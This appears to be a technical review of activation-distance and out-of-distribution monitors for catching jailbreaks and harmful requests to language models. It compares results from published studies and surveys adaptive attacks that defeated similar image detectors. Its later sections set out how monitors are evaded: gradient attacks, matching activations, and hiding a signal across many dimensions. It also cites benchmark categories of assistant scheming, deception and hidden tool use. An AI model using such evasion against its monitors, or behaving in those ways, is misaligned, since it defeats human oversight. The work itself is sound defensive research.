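In two other experiments by Ganguly and colleagues, the methods detected a change of subject far more easily than a difference in acceptability. When the reference set was mathematics problems, almost every method they tried could pick out texts about philosophy or cooking, often with a near-perfect AUROC. They also took pairs of replies from a public dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred, and treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better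 than chance at telling these apart. This was an extreme test, because the replies in a pair were often almost identical and many of the "safe" ones contained profanity.

### Are jailbreaks unusual by definition?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are out-of-distribution by definition because they must depart from natural language to work. They also argue that legitimate requests, though varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of the space of possible texts, so a jailbreak would fall outside that region whatever technique it used.

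Their best evidence is the test with 46 harmful prompts, all of them jailbreaks that disguised harmful requests as questions from a learner. A typical opening was "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". The detector still reached an AUROC of 0.98. However, the safe prompts all came from a single collection of general instructions, and the jailbreaks shared a recognizable style, which the detector may have picked up. The test did not include genuine questions from chemistry students, which would have been the natural control.

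The argument also uses "distribution" in two senses. A jailbreak may be unlike the examples in the model's safety training, which would explain why the model fails to refuse it. But the monitor compares the jailbreak with the reference set of ordinary requests, and a prompt can differ from the safety training examples while resembling what users write every day. Many harmful requests don't need a jailbreak. The typical model that Mishra and colleagues tested refused only about a third of the harmful requests they had reworded to sound milder, so a sender would often have had no reason to write anything strange.

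Tint, in *PROOD*, concludes that existing out-of-distribution detectors often struggle with prompts that seem harmless on the surface or depend on context, partly because they examine only the prompt. Tint therefore proposes analysing the model's response as well. This could help with the delivery notice, whose purpose becomes clearer once the text asks for a card number, but a monitor that waits for the response cannot stop the exchange before the model answers.

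Even if every jailbreak were unusual, a monitor would still have to tell jailbreaks from other unusual requests. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, argue that one-class detectors, which learn only from harmless inputs, mistake unfamiliar kinds of input for malicious ones. They tested JailDAM, an earlier one-class detector for models that accept both images and text. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that were harmful, was 0.95 in its original test but fell to 0.57 when they added harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, such as questions about medical images. Its recall, the share of harmful inputs it flagged, fell only from 0.98 to 0.95.

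JailDAM uses a separate encoder instead of the protected model's activations. Hua and colleagues also tried one-class distance on activations from a middle layer of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. With 414 harmless examples as the reference set, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.994 on the original JailDAM test, better than any earlier method they compared. They took this partly as a sign of how much safety-related information the activations contain, and partly as a warning about the test. All the test's harmless inputs came from one collection, so it included no unfamiliar harmless requests.

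### What differences in activations reflect

Better activations would help only if harmfulness changed them more than other features of a request do, and research on probes gives reason to doubt that it does. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from seven open models to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections as the training data, but they recognized between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, depending on the model and the training data.

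To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not activations. On familiar collections it was nearly as accurate as the probes, mostly above 95%. They then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewritten requests.

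Wang and colleagues confirmed that phrasing mattered by paraphrasing the harmless rewrites so that they no longer resembled the original instructions. The probes then classified between 83% and 100% of them correctly. The probes also reacted to individual words, raising false alarms for 40% to 80% of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process. Yet when three of the same models were asked directly whether requests were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The models could recognize harm, but the probes had learned easier cues that happened to separate the training collections.

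Unusual phrasing can raise a distance monitor's score even though the monitor does not learn such cues from harmful examples. In Wang and colleagues' plots of the activations, harmful requests and their harmless rewrites fell in the same clusters, while requests from other collections formed their own clusters. Distances between these activations may therefore reflect a request's wording or source collection more than its purpose. The plots show only the few directions in which activations vary most, so a difference related to harm could exist in other directions.

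Hua and colleagues found signs that activations differ between harmful and harmless requests by comparing pairs of almost identical requests, only one of which was harmful. One pair uses the verb "snipe", once for bidding on bargains at an online shop and once for shooting someone there. The harmful and harmless versions separated most clearly in the middle layers. This separation supports the idea that activations represent more than wording. But the researchers used the labels to measure it, and harmful requests may be easy to separate with labels without being unusually distant from ordinary ones.

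### Scoring against harmful examples

Hua and colleagues therefore use both kinds of example. Their method, representational contrastive scoring, first selects a layer with the help of the matched pairs. A small neural network then compresses each activation, from 4,096 numbers to 256 in a typical case, and learns to move harmless and harmful examples apart. In one version, the score of a new input $x$ is

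$$s(x) = \min_{b} D(x,b) - \min_{h} D(x,h)$$

Here $b$ ranges over the harmless datasets and $h$ over the harmful ones, and $D$ is the unsquared Mahalanobis distance. A high score means the input is closer to known harmful examples than to known harmless ones. The other version uses the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour of each kind.

The Mahalanobis version reached an average AUROC of 0.986 with LLaVA on a varied test set that had equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs and included a type of attack absent from the training data. The contrastive idea also helped JailDAM, whose AUROC on this test rose from 0.789 to 0.915 with a second component trained on harmful inputs.

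Hua and colleagues describe their method as out-of-distribution detection with outlier exposure, but their analysis suggests it is closer to a classifier. They show that the score approximates the log of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input is among harmful examples with how probable it is among harmless ones. A classifier with two labelled classes uses the same comparison.

The two kinds of monitor can disagree about inputs unlike anything in either class. Suppose a strange request is at distance 30 from the nearest harmless dataset and 32 from the nearest harmful one, while typical harmless requests are at distance about 5 from theirs. A one-class monitor flags the request because 30 is far from normal. A contrastive monitor that flags positive scores lets it through, because the request's score is 30 − 32 = −2. Letting it through is right if the request is an innocent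 question in a new language, but wrong if it is a new form of attack.

One experiment used jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. Each message looked fairly innocent, but the sequence became more harmful as it went on. Both versions of contrastive scoring failed to detect these attacks when the training data contained no examples of them, but five to ten examples improved detection dramatically. The method adapts quickly to harms somebody has already found, but it loses the main advantage of anomaly detection, the chance to catch harms nobody has listed.

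### How a high AUROC can hide false alarms

The contrastive detector with an AUROC of 0.986 caught 97.2% of harmful inputs, but it also flagged 15.2% of harmless ones on average. With Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, the AUROC was 0.981 and the false positive rate was 24.2%. A detector can have a high AUROC and still flag many harmless inputs because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank inputs, not on the threshold in use.

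Hua and colleagues set their threshold on data held out from training. If harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources score somewhat higher than the harmless training data but still lower than most attacks, many of them cross the threshold even though the ranking remains nearly perfect. The false positive rate also varied widely with the random starting point of training, and was 2.8% in the best of 20 runs with LLaVA.

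A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, as Hua and colleagues point out. They expect recall to remain high because the AUROC is high, but a high AUROC does not guarantee this. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 harmless requests score higher than every harmful request, and the other 980 score lower than every harmful request. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that limits false alarms to 1% of harmless requests would fall among those 20, so the monitor would catch no harmful requests. Unusual but harmless requests could produce this pattern.

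Unlike AUROC, precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and ordinary requests, a recall of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 15.2% give a precision of 86%. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, the same rates would give a precision of about 6%.

### Adding distance to a guard model

Feng and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate of 1% on familiar harmless conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests whether monitors detect kinds of failure that were absent from the monitors' training data. Existing guard models were trained on a very wide range of harmful text, so the researchers trained new ones on about 85,000 conversations that excluded the seven kinds of failure used for testing.

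The distance detector fits a Gaussian to the guard model's activations for safe conversations, taken from the last token in the final layer. Feng and colleagues add its score to the guard model's:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{distance}}(x)$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the choice does not depend on the seven new kinds. Unlike a contrastive score, this sum can flag a conversation that resembles nothing in the training data, if the distance is large enough. They also tried adding perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The table shows the percentage of failures each monitor caught when built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

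| Kind of failure | Guard model | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
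| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

Distance raised the average by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points for each of the six models that Feng and colleagues tested. In one family of models, the best combination with a 1.5-billion-parameter model caught slightly more failures than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Training the guard model on more kinds of failure was less dependable. It helped with some unseen kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference to most.

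Most of these failures are misconduct by the assistant, and the monitors take whole conversations as input, including the replies. The jailbreak result is therefore the most relevant to a monitor of requests. Distance helped most with jailbreaks, raising recall by 18 points. The monitors still barely detected insecure code and deception about tools, even though a human reader would find such conversations very different from the training data. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training.

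The improvement also depended on which model supplied the activations. Distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8% when it used activations from the guard model, which had been trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations. Average recall reached only 39.4% with activations from the same model before that training. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the guard model's training on harmful examples, even though the distance detector itself used none.

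## Adaptive attackers and the record of image detectors

The harmful requests in these tests mostly came from people who were not trying to get past a monitor. Deliberate evasion has a much longer record in image classification. Researchers have been proposing detectors for abnormal images for about a decade, including several that use the same distances, and other researchers have been breaking them.

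### What an adaptive attacker knows and wants

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a standard for testing defences against adaptive attackers. The defender first settles every detail of the defence. The attacker then uses any knowledge of how it works to design an attack, limited only by the threat model, which defines what the attacker can know and do. If the defender changes the defence afterwards, the attacker may adapt again.

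Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows about the detector |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Nothing, not even that it exists |
| Limited-knowledge | Its type and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data |
| Perfect-knowledge | Everything, including its parameters |

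A zero-knowledge attacker is not adaptive, although many detectors face no other kind in their authors' tests.

Threat models also differ in what the attacker can observe. An attacker with white-box access knows the parameters of the model and the detector, and so can calculate the score's gradient. The gradient is a list of how fast the score would rise or fall if each number in the input were changed slightly on its own. An attacker with black-box access sees only responses, which may include the score or only whether the input passed. If the responses include the score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped. Carlini and Wagner call their limited-knowledge attack a black-box attack, but when the detector is separate from the classifier, their attacker still knows the classifier's parameters and lacks only the detector's.

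The number of tries also matters. An attacker with white-box access can test any number of inputs on a private copy, so the operator sees only the final one, while an attacker with black-box access has to send every try through the operator's system. Repeated tries are especially useful against a defence with a random element. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined one that misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, with errors that varied between runs. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence made a mistake. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 submissions is about 92%.

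Passing the detector is only half of the attacker's goal, because the input must also keep its intended effect. If $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold, the attacker needs an input $x'$ such that

$$s(x') \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad x' \text{ has the intended effect.}$$

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that both evade the detector and have the effect the attacker intended. That effect is a harmful answer from a language model or, in image research, usually a mistake by a classifier. An adversarial example usually means an image with a change that is too small for people to notice but makes the classifier choose the wrong label. In other studies, the attacker wants an image from an unfamiliar source to pass as ordinary, which is closer to the problem a distance monitor faces.

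Evading the detector can conflict with achieving the attack's intended effect. In an experiment in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), an attack that put too much weight on evasion got past the detector every time but had its intended effect in only 11% of cases. A detection rate of zero therefore does not by itself prove that an attack worked.

### Why tests with old attacks mislead

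The easiest way to test a detector is to run it on images from existing attacks, but these images share features that come from the particular attack, and a new attacker need not reproduce them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that common attacks tend to produce images that either make the classifier abnormally confident in its wrong answer or only just cross the boundary between two classes, so that a little random noise changes the answer again.

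Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that added noise to an image and measured how the classifier's logits changed. The paper that introduced the detector reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their logits resembled those of ordinary images from another class, and the detector then caught at most 17% of them. When they also adjusted the attack for the noise, the detector caught none, though it flagged some unaltered images by mistake.

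A difference between normal and altered images can also be an accident of the dataset. Carlini and Wagner re-examined a detector that worked well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The detector relied on altered images varying in directions in which normal images hardly varied. This difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in MNIST and which the attack had changed slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid changing images in those directions.

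This case is especially concerning for distance monitors. Mahalanobis distance gives great weight to directions in which the reference set hardly varies, so it is very sensitive to careless changes in those directions, but a careful attacker can avoid making them.

Standard tests of out-of-distribution detectors have a similar gap. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that benchmarks such as OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests, cover natural differences between datasets and ordinary image corruption, but not deliberate evasion. A high score on them is therefore little evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker.

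### Rules for a fair test

Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations to anyone proposing a detector:

- Use the strongest known attacks, since many detectors that stop a quick, simple attack fail against a better one.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector also fails.
- Report both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and give at least the recall at a false positive rate of 1%.
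- Test on more than MNIST, because detectors that worked on handwritten digits often failed on photographs.
- Publish the source code. For seven of the ten detectors they examined, the code was unavailable even on request.

By 2020 the second recommendation had become common practice, but it was not enough. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, at least in part, even though the developers of nearly all of them had run an adaptive test. The attacks needed no new techniques. The developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or built one so complicated that its parts interfered with each other.

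One detector checked whether random noise changed the classifier's prediction and how many steps it took to turn an image into an adversarial example. It was originally tested against an attack that had four aims at once. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack, which searched for images that passed both checks. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

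They conclude that a fair test needs an attack designed by hand for the specific defence. The tester should keep the attack simple, concentrate on the parts of the defence that matter, and make sure the quantity the attack optimises corresponds to success. Withstanding a fixed set of attacks is only a sanity check, they argue, because for any given attack someone can build an insecure defence that stops it.

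How successes are counted also matters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the defence as broken on an image if any of them works. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

### Ten detectors re-examined

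The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested came from seven papers, all published within about a year. Six were much less effective than their authors had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, when that attacker used a strong attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker evaded all ten. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. On CIFAR-10, the altered images that got past each detector still looked the same as the originals to a person.

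Three of the ten detectors are relevant to monitors that read activations. The first was a small neural network trained to recognize attacks from the classifier's inner activations, much like a probe. It had detected 99% of images from simple attacks. It caught 81% of images from a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but also wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. An attack designed to evade the detector defeated it completely. This attack had to change the images 34% more on average than it would have without the detector, but the changes were still invisible.

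Another detector resembled a distance monitor more closely. It compared a new image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of every training image with the same label, and added up a score in which nearer images counted for more. A low score meant that the new image lay in a sparsely populated region. Carlini and Wagner describe this as effectively a nearest-neighbour method. On CIFAR-10 it failed even when the attacker had not adapted to it, because 80% of the altered images scored as more normal than the originals. On MNIST it detected ordinary attacks, but a tailored attack got past it by increasing the average change to the image from 2.05 to 3.81 in Euclidean distance, which people could begin to notice.

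Keeping the training data secret did not help this detector. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker 5% of the training images and the defender the other 95%. The attacker built a separate density estimate from its 5% and designed altered images to evade that estimate. These images evaded the defender's detector as well as images made with knowledge of its training data, with changes of the same size.

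The most successful of the ten detectors ran each image through the classifier many times, switching off a random selection of the network's units each time, and flagged the image if the answers varied. It did not measure distance. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack largely failed. The detector still caught 60% of the images, and a tester who stopped there would have reported it as fairly secure. They then found that they had been optimizing an unsuitable quantity, and with a better one, 98% of the attacks succeeded.

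### Distance scores under attack

Five years later, much larger networks had made distance a far better detector of unfamiliar images. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether they had also made it more secure. The task was to tell photographs of 100 familiar classes from photographs of ten others, as it was when Ren and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with its relative form. Fort used a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, first trained on a very large collection of pictures.

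Fort then altered 128 of the unfamiliar photographs, following the gradient for 30 small steps to lower their scores. The table gives the AUROC before the attack and after changes of at most 1/255 in any pixel value, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. In the last two rows, the unfamiliar images are photographs of house numbers, which are much easier to distinguish from the familiar images.

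| Unfamiliar images | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten other classes | Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Ten other classes | Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Ten other classes | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| House numbers | Mahalanobis | 0.994 | 0.345 |
| House numbers | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.972 | 0.432 |

An AUROC of 0.413 means that the detector rated the altered unfamiliar photograph as more normal than a genuine familiar one in 59% of pairs. House numbers were almost perfectly separable before the attack, but their figures afterwards were even lower. A large initial distance from the reference set therefore gave no protection.

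Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence had already failed in the same way. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested two such detectors that caught close to 85% of unmodified images from unfamiliar sources. When the researchers used white-box access to alter such images, the detectors missed up to 99.8% of them. The study also reports successful attacks on a commercial content-moderation service using only the service's output probabilities.

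Borji reversed the usual adversarial example by making large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 photographs so that people could no longer tell what they showed, while the classifier still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence. In a small trial with five participants, people recognized 85% of the unaltered photographs but only about 8% of the most heavily altered ones. An operator would want to catch such images because the classifier's answer is no longer based on anything a person can see.

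Maximum softmax probability and energy, with thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary photographs, detected none of these images, while Mahalanobis distance detected all of them. When Borji let the attack take Mahalanobis distance into account, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The changes to the images were as large as before, and the classifier still kept its label in at least 99% of cases.

The altered images also passed a second Mahalanobis detector, which Borji had fitted to different photographs. Borji concludes that the attacker needs to know only that a detector of this type is in use, not its parameters. This is true if the attacker has the classifier that computes the activations. Two large samples from the same source have nearly the same mean and covariance, so detectors fitted to them are nearly identical. The experiment did not test an attacker without the classifier.

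Variations on the detector made little difference. A detector at an earlier layer still caught 22% of the images when the attack targeted only the distance in the last hidden layer, but neither detector caught any when the attack accounted for both layers. With a vision transformer instead of the original network, the detector caught only 43% of the images before the attacker adapted and none afterwards.

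A version with a separate covariance matrix for each class also detected none of the adapted images when Borji set its threshold on held-out photographs. Borji had first set the threshold on the same photographs used to estimate the means and covariances. With that threshold, the version appeared to resist every attack only because it flagged most images, including 77% of new ordinary photographs.

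### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of the reference set, which might seem to leave an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. It is also harder to attack with gradients, because an image's nearest neighbours can change abruptly as the image changes, and a count of their labels changes in whole-number steps.

The best-known test case is the method in Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). It compares an image's activations at several layers with those of the training images and checks the labels of the nearest ones. If those labels disagree, the method gives its answer low credibility, and an operator can reject the image. On handwritten digits altered by one simple attack, the method classified 54.9% correctly, compared with 27.1% for the same network without it. Most of its wrong answers had low credibility.

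Papernot and McDaniel also tried their own adaptive attack in 2018. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) presented a stronger one, which replaces the abrupt choice of neighbours with an approximation that has a usable gradient. The attack found small changes to handwritten digits that defeated the method. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) reports that the original method is also weak on CIFAR-10 unless the underlying network was trained to resist attacks.

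Borji tested a nearest-neighbour detector of the kind Sun and colleagues proposed, which compares only the directions of activations. It flagged none of the altered images, even before the attacker adapted, because their activations pointed in much the same directions as those of ordinary photographs.

### Why these scores are easy to lower

Developers train a neural network by calculating how its output would change with each parameter and adjusting the parameters accordingly. This requires the network's operations to be smooth, or nearly so. The same calculation can show how the output changes with each number in the input. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance are also smooth functions of the activation, so the score has a gradient with respect to the image. An attacker can use this gradient to change the image in ways that lower the score.

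The large number of pixels makes this very effective. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value, then for small changes

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

If each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest reduction in the score under this approximation is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, a sum over all pixel values. The images in Fort's main experiment had 384 × 384 pixels with three colour values each, or 442,368 values in all. Suppose that every $g_i$ has a size of 1 and that $\varepsilon$ is 1/255. Changing one value can then lower the score by only about 0.004, but changing all of them can lower it by about 1,700. In one of Fort's examples, the score of an aeroplane photograph fell from about 2,800 to about 600, below the typical score of about 1,000 for familiar images.

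Random changes of the same size would barely move the score, because about half would raise it and half would lower it. In the invented example, the score would typically change by less than 3. So a detector can be very stable under random noise and still fail against an attacker.

The attacker can also alter an image to match the activations of a particular ordinary image, instead of trying to lower its score directly. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach against several detectors. If the two images produce the same activation, they get the same score under Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance or any other formula computed from that activation, so choosing a better formula cannot help.

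An attacker who makes an image's activations match those of an ordinary picture of another class can usually both evade the detector and change the label, because the classifier computes the label from those same activations. With a language model, however, a harmful request whose activations perfectly match those of a harmless one might no longer produce the harmful answer.

Hiding the gradient offers limited protection. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for images that detectors would wrongly accept, using only the detectors' scores. They moved and rotated photographs of house numbers, adjusted the colours, or produced new house numbers with an image generator, and they avoided noise-like changes. One Mahalanobis detector was meant to accept CIFAR-10 photographs, which show animals and vehicles,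 but it usually rated the generated house numbers as more normal than those photographs. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.169.

Images can therefore score low without pixel-by-pixel tampering. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) found something similar when they changed the style of photographs, such as the vividness of the colours or the sharpness of the outlines. This changed the pixels far more than ordinary attacks do, but moved the activations by a similar amount or less. A leading detector built for pixel-level attacks caught 0.04% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

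### Detectors that held up better

Some detectors lost much less than others. In Fort's experiment the relative Mahalanobis distance lost less than half as much AUROC as the plain version on the ten other classes, although the advantage was small for house numbers. Averaging the scores of two networks helped as well. At a somewhat lower image resolution, each network alone fell from about 0.97 to about 0.55 with Mahalanobis distance, while the average of the two fell from 0.979 to 0.687. With relative distance, the average fell from 0.977 to 0.786. (Fort prints this last drop as 9 points, but the two figures are 19 points apart.)

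The attack in these tests was adaptive because it targeted the average score, but it was basic, and Fort describes its step size as arbitrarily chosen. When a basic attack fails or only partly succeeds, a better one may still work, so the AUROC of 0.786 is an upper limit on how well the combination would do against a stronger attacker.

Image resolution made an even larger difference. The original photographs had only 32 × 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them before the attack. When the attack had to change the small photographs instead, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.980 to 0.931. Each original pixel becomes 144 pixels in the enlarged picture, and the attacker could no longer adjust those 144 separately, which left less room to lower the score with changes of a given size. However, Fort compared the two cases at a limit of 1/255, while Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes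 of 8/255 in their tests on CIFAR-10. The small photographs might not resist the attack at that larger limit.

Randomness made a detector harder to evade in a more demanding test. Carlini and Wagner's strongest attack got past the detector that switches off random units, but on CIFAR-10 it needed changes to the images about five times as large as without the detector. Carlini and Wagner judged this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", though the changes were still invisible to people.

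Tramèr and colleagues also expected one detector to withstand their attacks. It used a separate network for each class, trained to reject altered images of other classes. The original evaluation used a sensible adaptive attack, but that attack was partly aimed at raising the scores of all the networks, when fooling one was enough. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, the share of altered images that the defence handled properly fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, at a false positive rate of 5%. Longer attacks with more starting points lowered the figures by only one more percentage point. Some of the resistance therefore seems to be real, although 37% is less than the same kind of training achieves when applied directly to the classifier.

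Yoon and colleagues compared more than a dozen detectors. At least seven performed almost equally well on the standard test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but very differently under attack. The table gives the AUROC of three of them.

| Detector | Standard test | Small pixel changes | Moved or rotated | Changed colours | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
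| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

ATOM, a classifier trained on unfamiliar images, including altered ones, resisted the small pixel changes that its training prepares it for but did much worse on generated house numbers. CSI combines several measures computed from the activations of a network trained without labels. It held up well against the generated house numbers but not against small pixel changes, and it took almost six times as long per image as the Mahalanobis detector. When the unfamiliar images were generated faces, its AUROC was 0.484. An attacker with white-box access and a free choice of changes could probably lower these figures further, because the searches could vary only five quantities when moving or rotating images, four when changing colours and 64 when using the generator.

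Attackers who do not have the protected network may find evasion harder. Borji's altered images depended heavily on the network they were made for. At one level of change, a second network gave the original label to half of the images made for the first, while the first gave it to only 23% of those made for the second. On larger photographs, the figure was 10% or less. On handwritten digits, however, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against a detector they had trained themselves, and 98% of these also worked on the defender's version when they allowed somewhat larger changes. Keeping the network secret may therefore protect a detector more than keeping its reference set secret, but how much more depends on the task and on how closely the attacker can imitate the network.

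## Why an input can look normal to the monitor and still be harmful

The attackers in these image experiments could adjust thousands of pixel values, which the sender of a text request cannot do. But a harmful text request can still get a low score because the monitor reduces an activation to a single distance, or because it has no information about what the sender wants.

### Different requests with similar activations

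A monitor that uses Mahalanobis distance passes any request whose activation scores below a threshold. The activations that pass fill an ellipsoid around the mean. Two activations on opposite sides of the mean can have the same score and still be far apart, so a low score doesn't show that a request resembles any particular ordinary request.

Nearest-neighbour distance requires closeness to particular examples, so it matters whether requests with similar activations also have similar meanings. For ordinary text, they often do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer language model almost never gives two different prompts exactly the same activation at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with identical activations. The closest pairs they inspected were almost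 identical pieces of code, typically differing only in blank lines at the end.

However, these prompts were a random sample of existing text, while an attacker can search for unusual matches. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>102</sup> possible requests of 20 tokens, though most are nonsense. The attacker also doesn't need a near-perfect match, because a useful monitor has to pass ordinary requests on many topics, so its threshold must allow much larger differences than a few blank lines cause.

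The activations of different inputs can also converge in special cases. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared the final activations of a sequence with those of a copy that repeats its last token once more. They proved that the difference shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of a token's position fades with distance. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can then erase what remains. In a related test, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits.

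Matching the final activation of a harmless request is little use to an attacker, because the model then predicts the same next token. An attacker gains more by matching only the activation that the monitor reads. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), detectors of this type typically read a single layer and token position. Later layers also use attention to draw on activations at earlier positions, so two requests can match at the monitored point and still lead to different answers.

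### How a sum hides a strong signal

A request can also pass with an activation that is extremely unusual in one direction, because the distance adds up the departures in all directions. Suppose that an activation consists of $d$ independent numbers, and that for ordinary requests each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

$$D_M(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2$$

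For ordinary requests, this score follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With $d = 4{,}096$ numbers, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 91. A threshold of about 4,310 flags 1% of ordinary requests.

Suppose a harmful request is unusual in only one direction. If the other 4,095 numbers contribute their average of 1 each, the remaining number can add about 215 before the total reaches the threshold. That number can therefore lie nearly 15 standard deviations from its mean without causing a flag. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, all at a 1% false positive rate.

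| Numbers in the score | Threshold | Largest unflagged departure in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 2.6 standard deviations |
| 15 | 30.6 | 4.1 |
| 256 | 311.6 | 7.5 |
| 4,096 | 4,309.5 | 14.6 |

The contributions of the other numbers vary around their average, so the monitor flags about half of the requests at this limit. For a departure of 8 standard deviations, a monitor that uses 4,096 numbers flags only about 5% of harmful requests, while one that uses 15 flags nearly all of them.

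In this idealized case, only the total length of the shift from the mean matters. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations in all 4,096 directions is as hard to detect as a shift of 14.6 standard deviations in one. Maciejewski and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 2,000 uncorrelated numbers. They moved unusual points 8 units from the mean, either along one axis or spread across half or all of the axes, and the scores were about the same. With 5,000 reference points, the scores did not separate these points from new ordinary ones. Even with a perfect estimate of the covariance, recall would have been only about 9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

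Nearest-neighbour distance also adds up differences in all directions, so it dilutes a strong signal in the same way. *CORE* (2026) describes a further problem called hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, a few reference examples become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points, which can make an unusual input seem close to an ordinary cluster.

A monitor can reduce the dilution by measuring distance over fewer numbers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that applies Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of probes at each layer instead of to the activations. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes another that first projects the activations onto the directions in which they vary most.

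A departure in any direction the monitor omits adds nothing to the score. A monitor that keeps 15 of 4,096 directions limits a departure in one of those 15 to about 4 standard deviations, but doesn't limit departures in the other 4,081.

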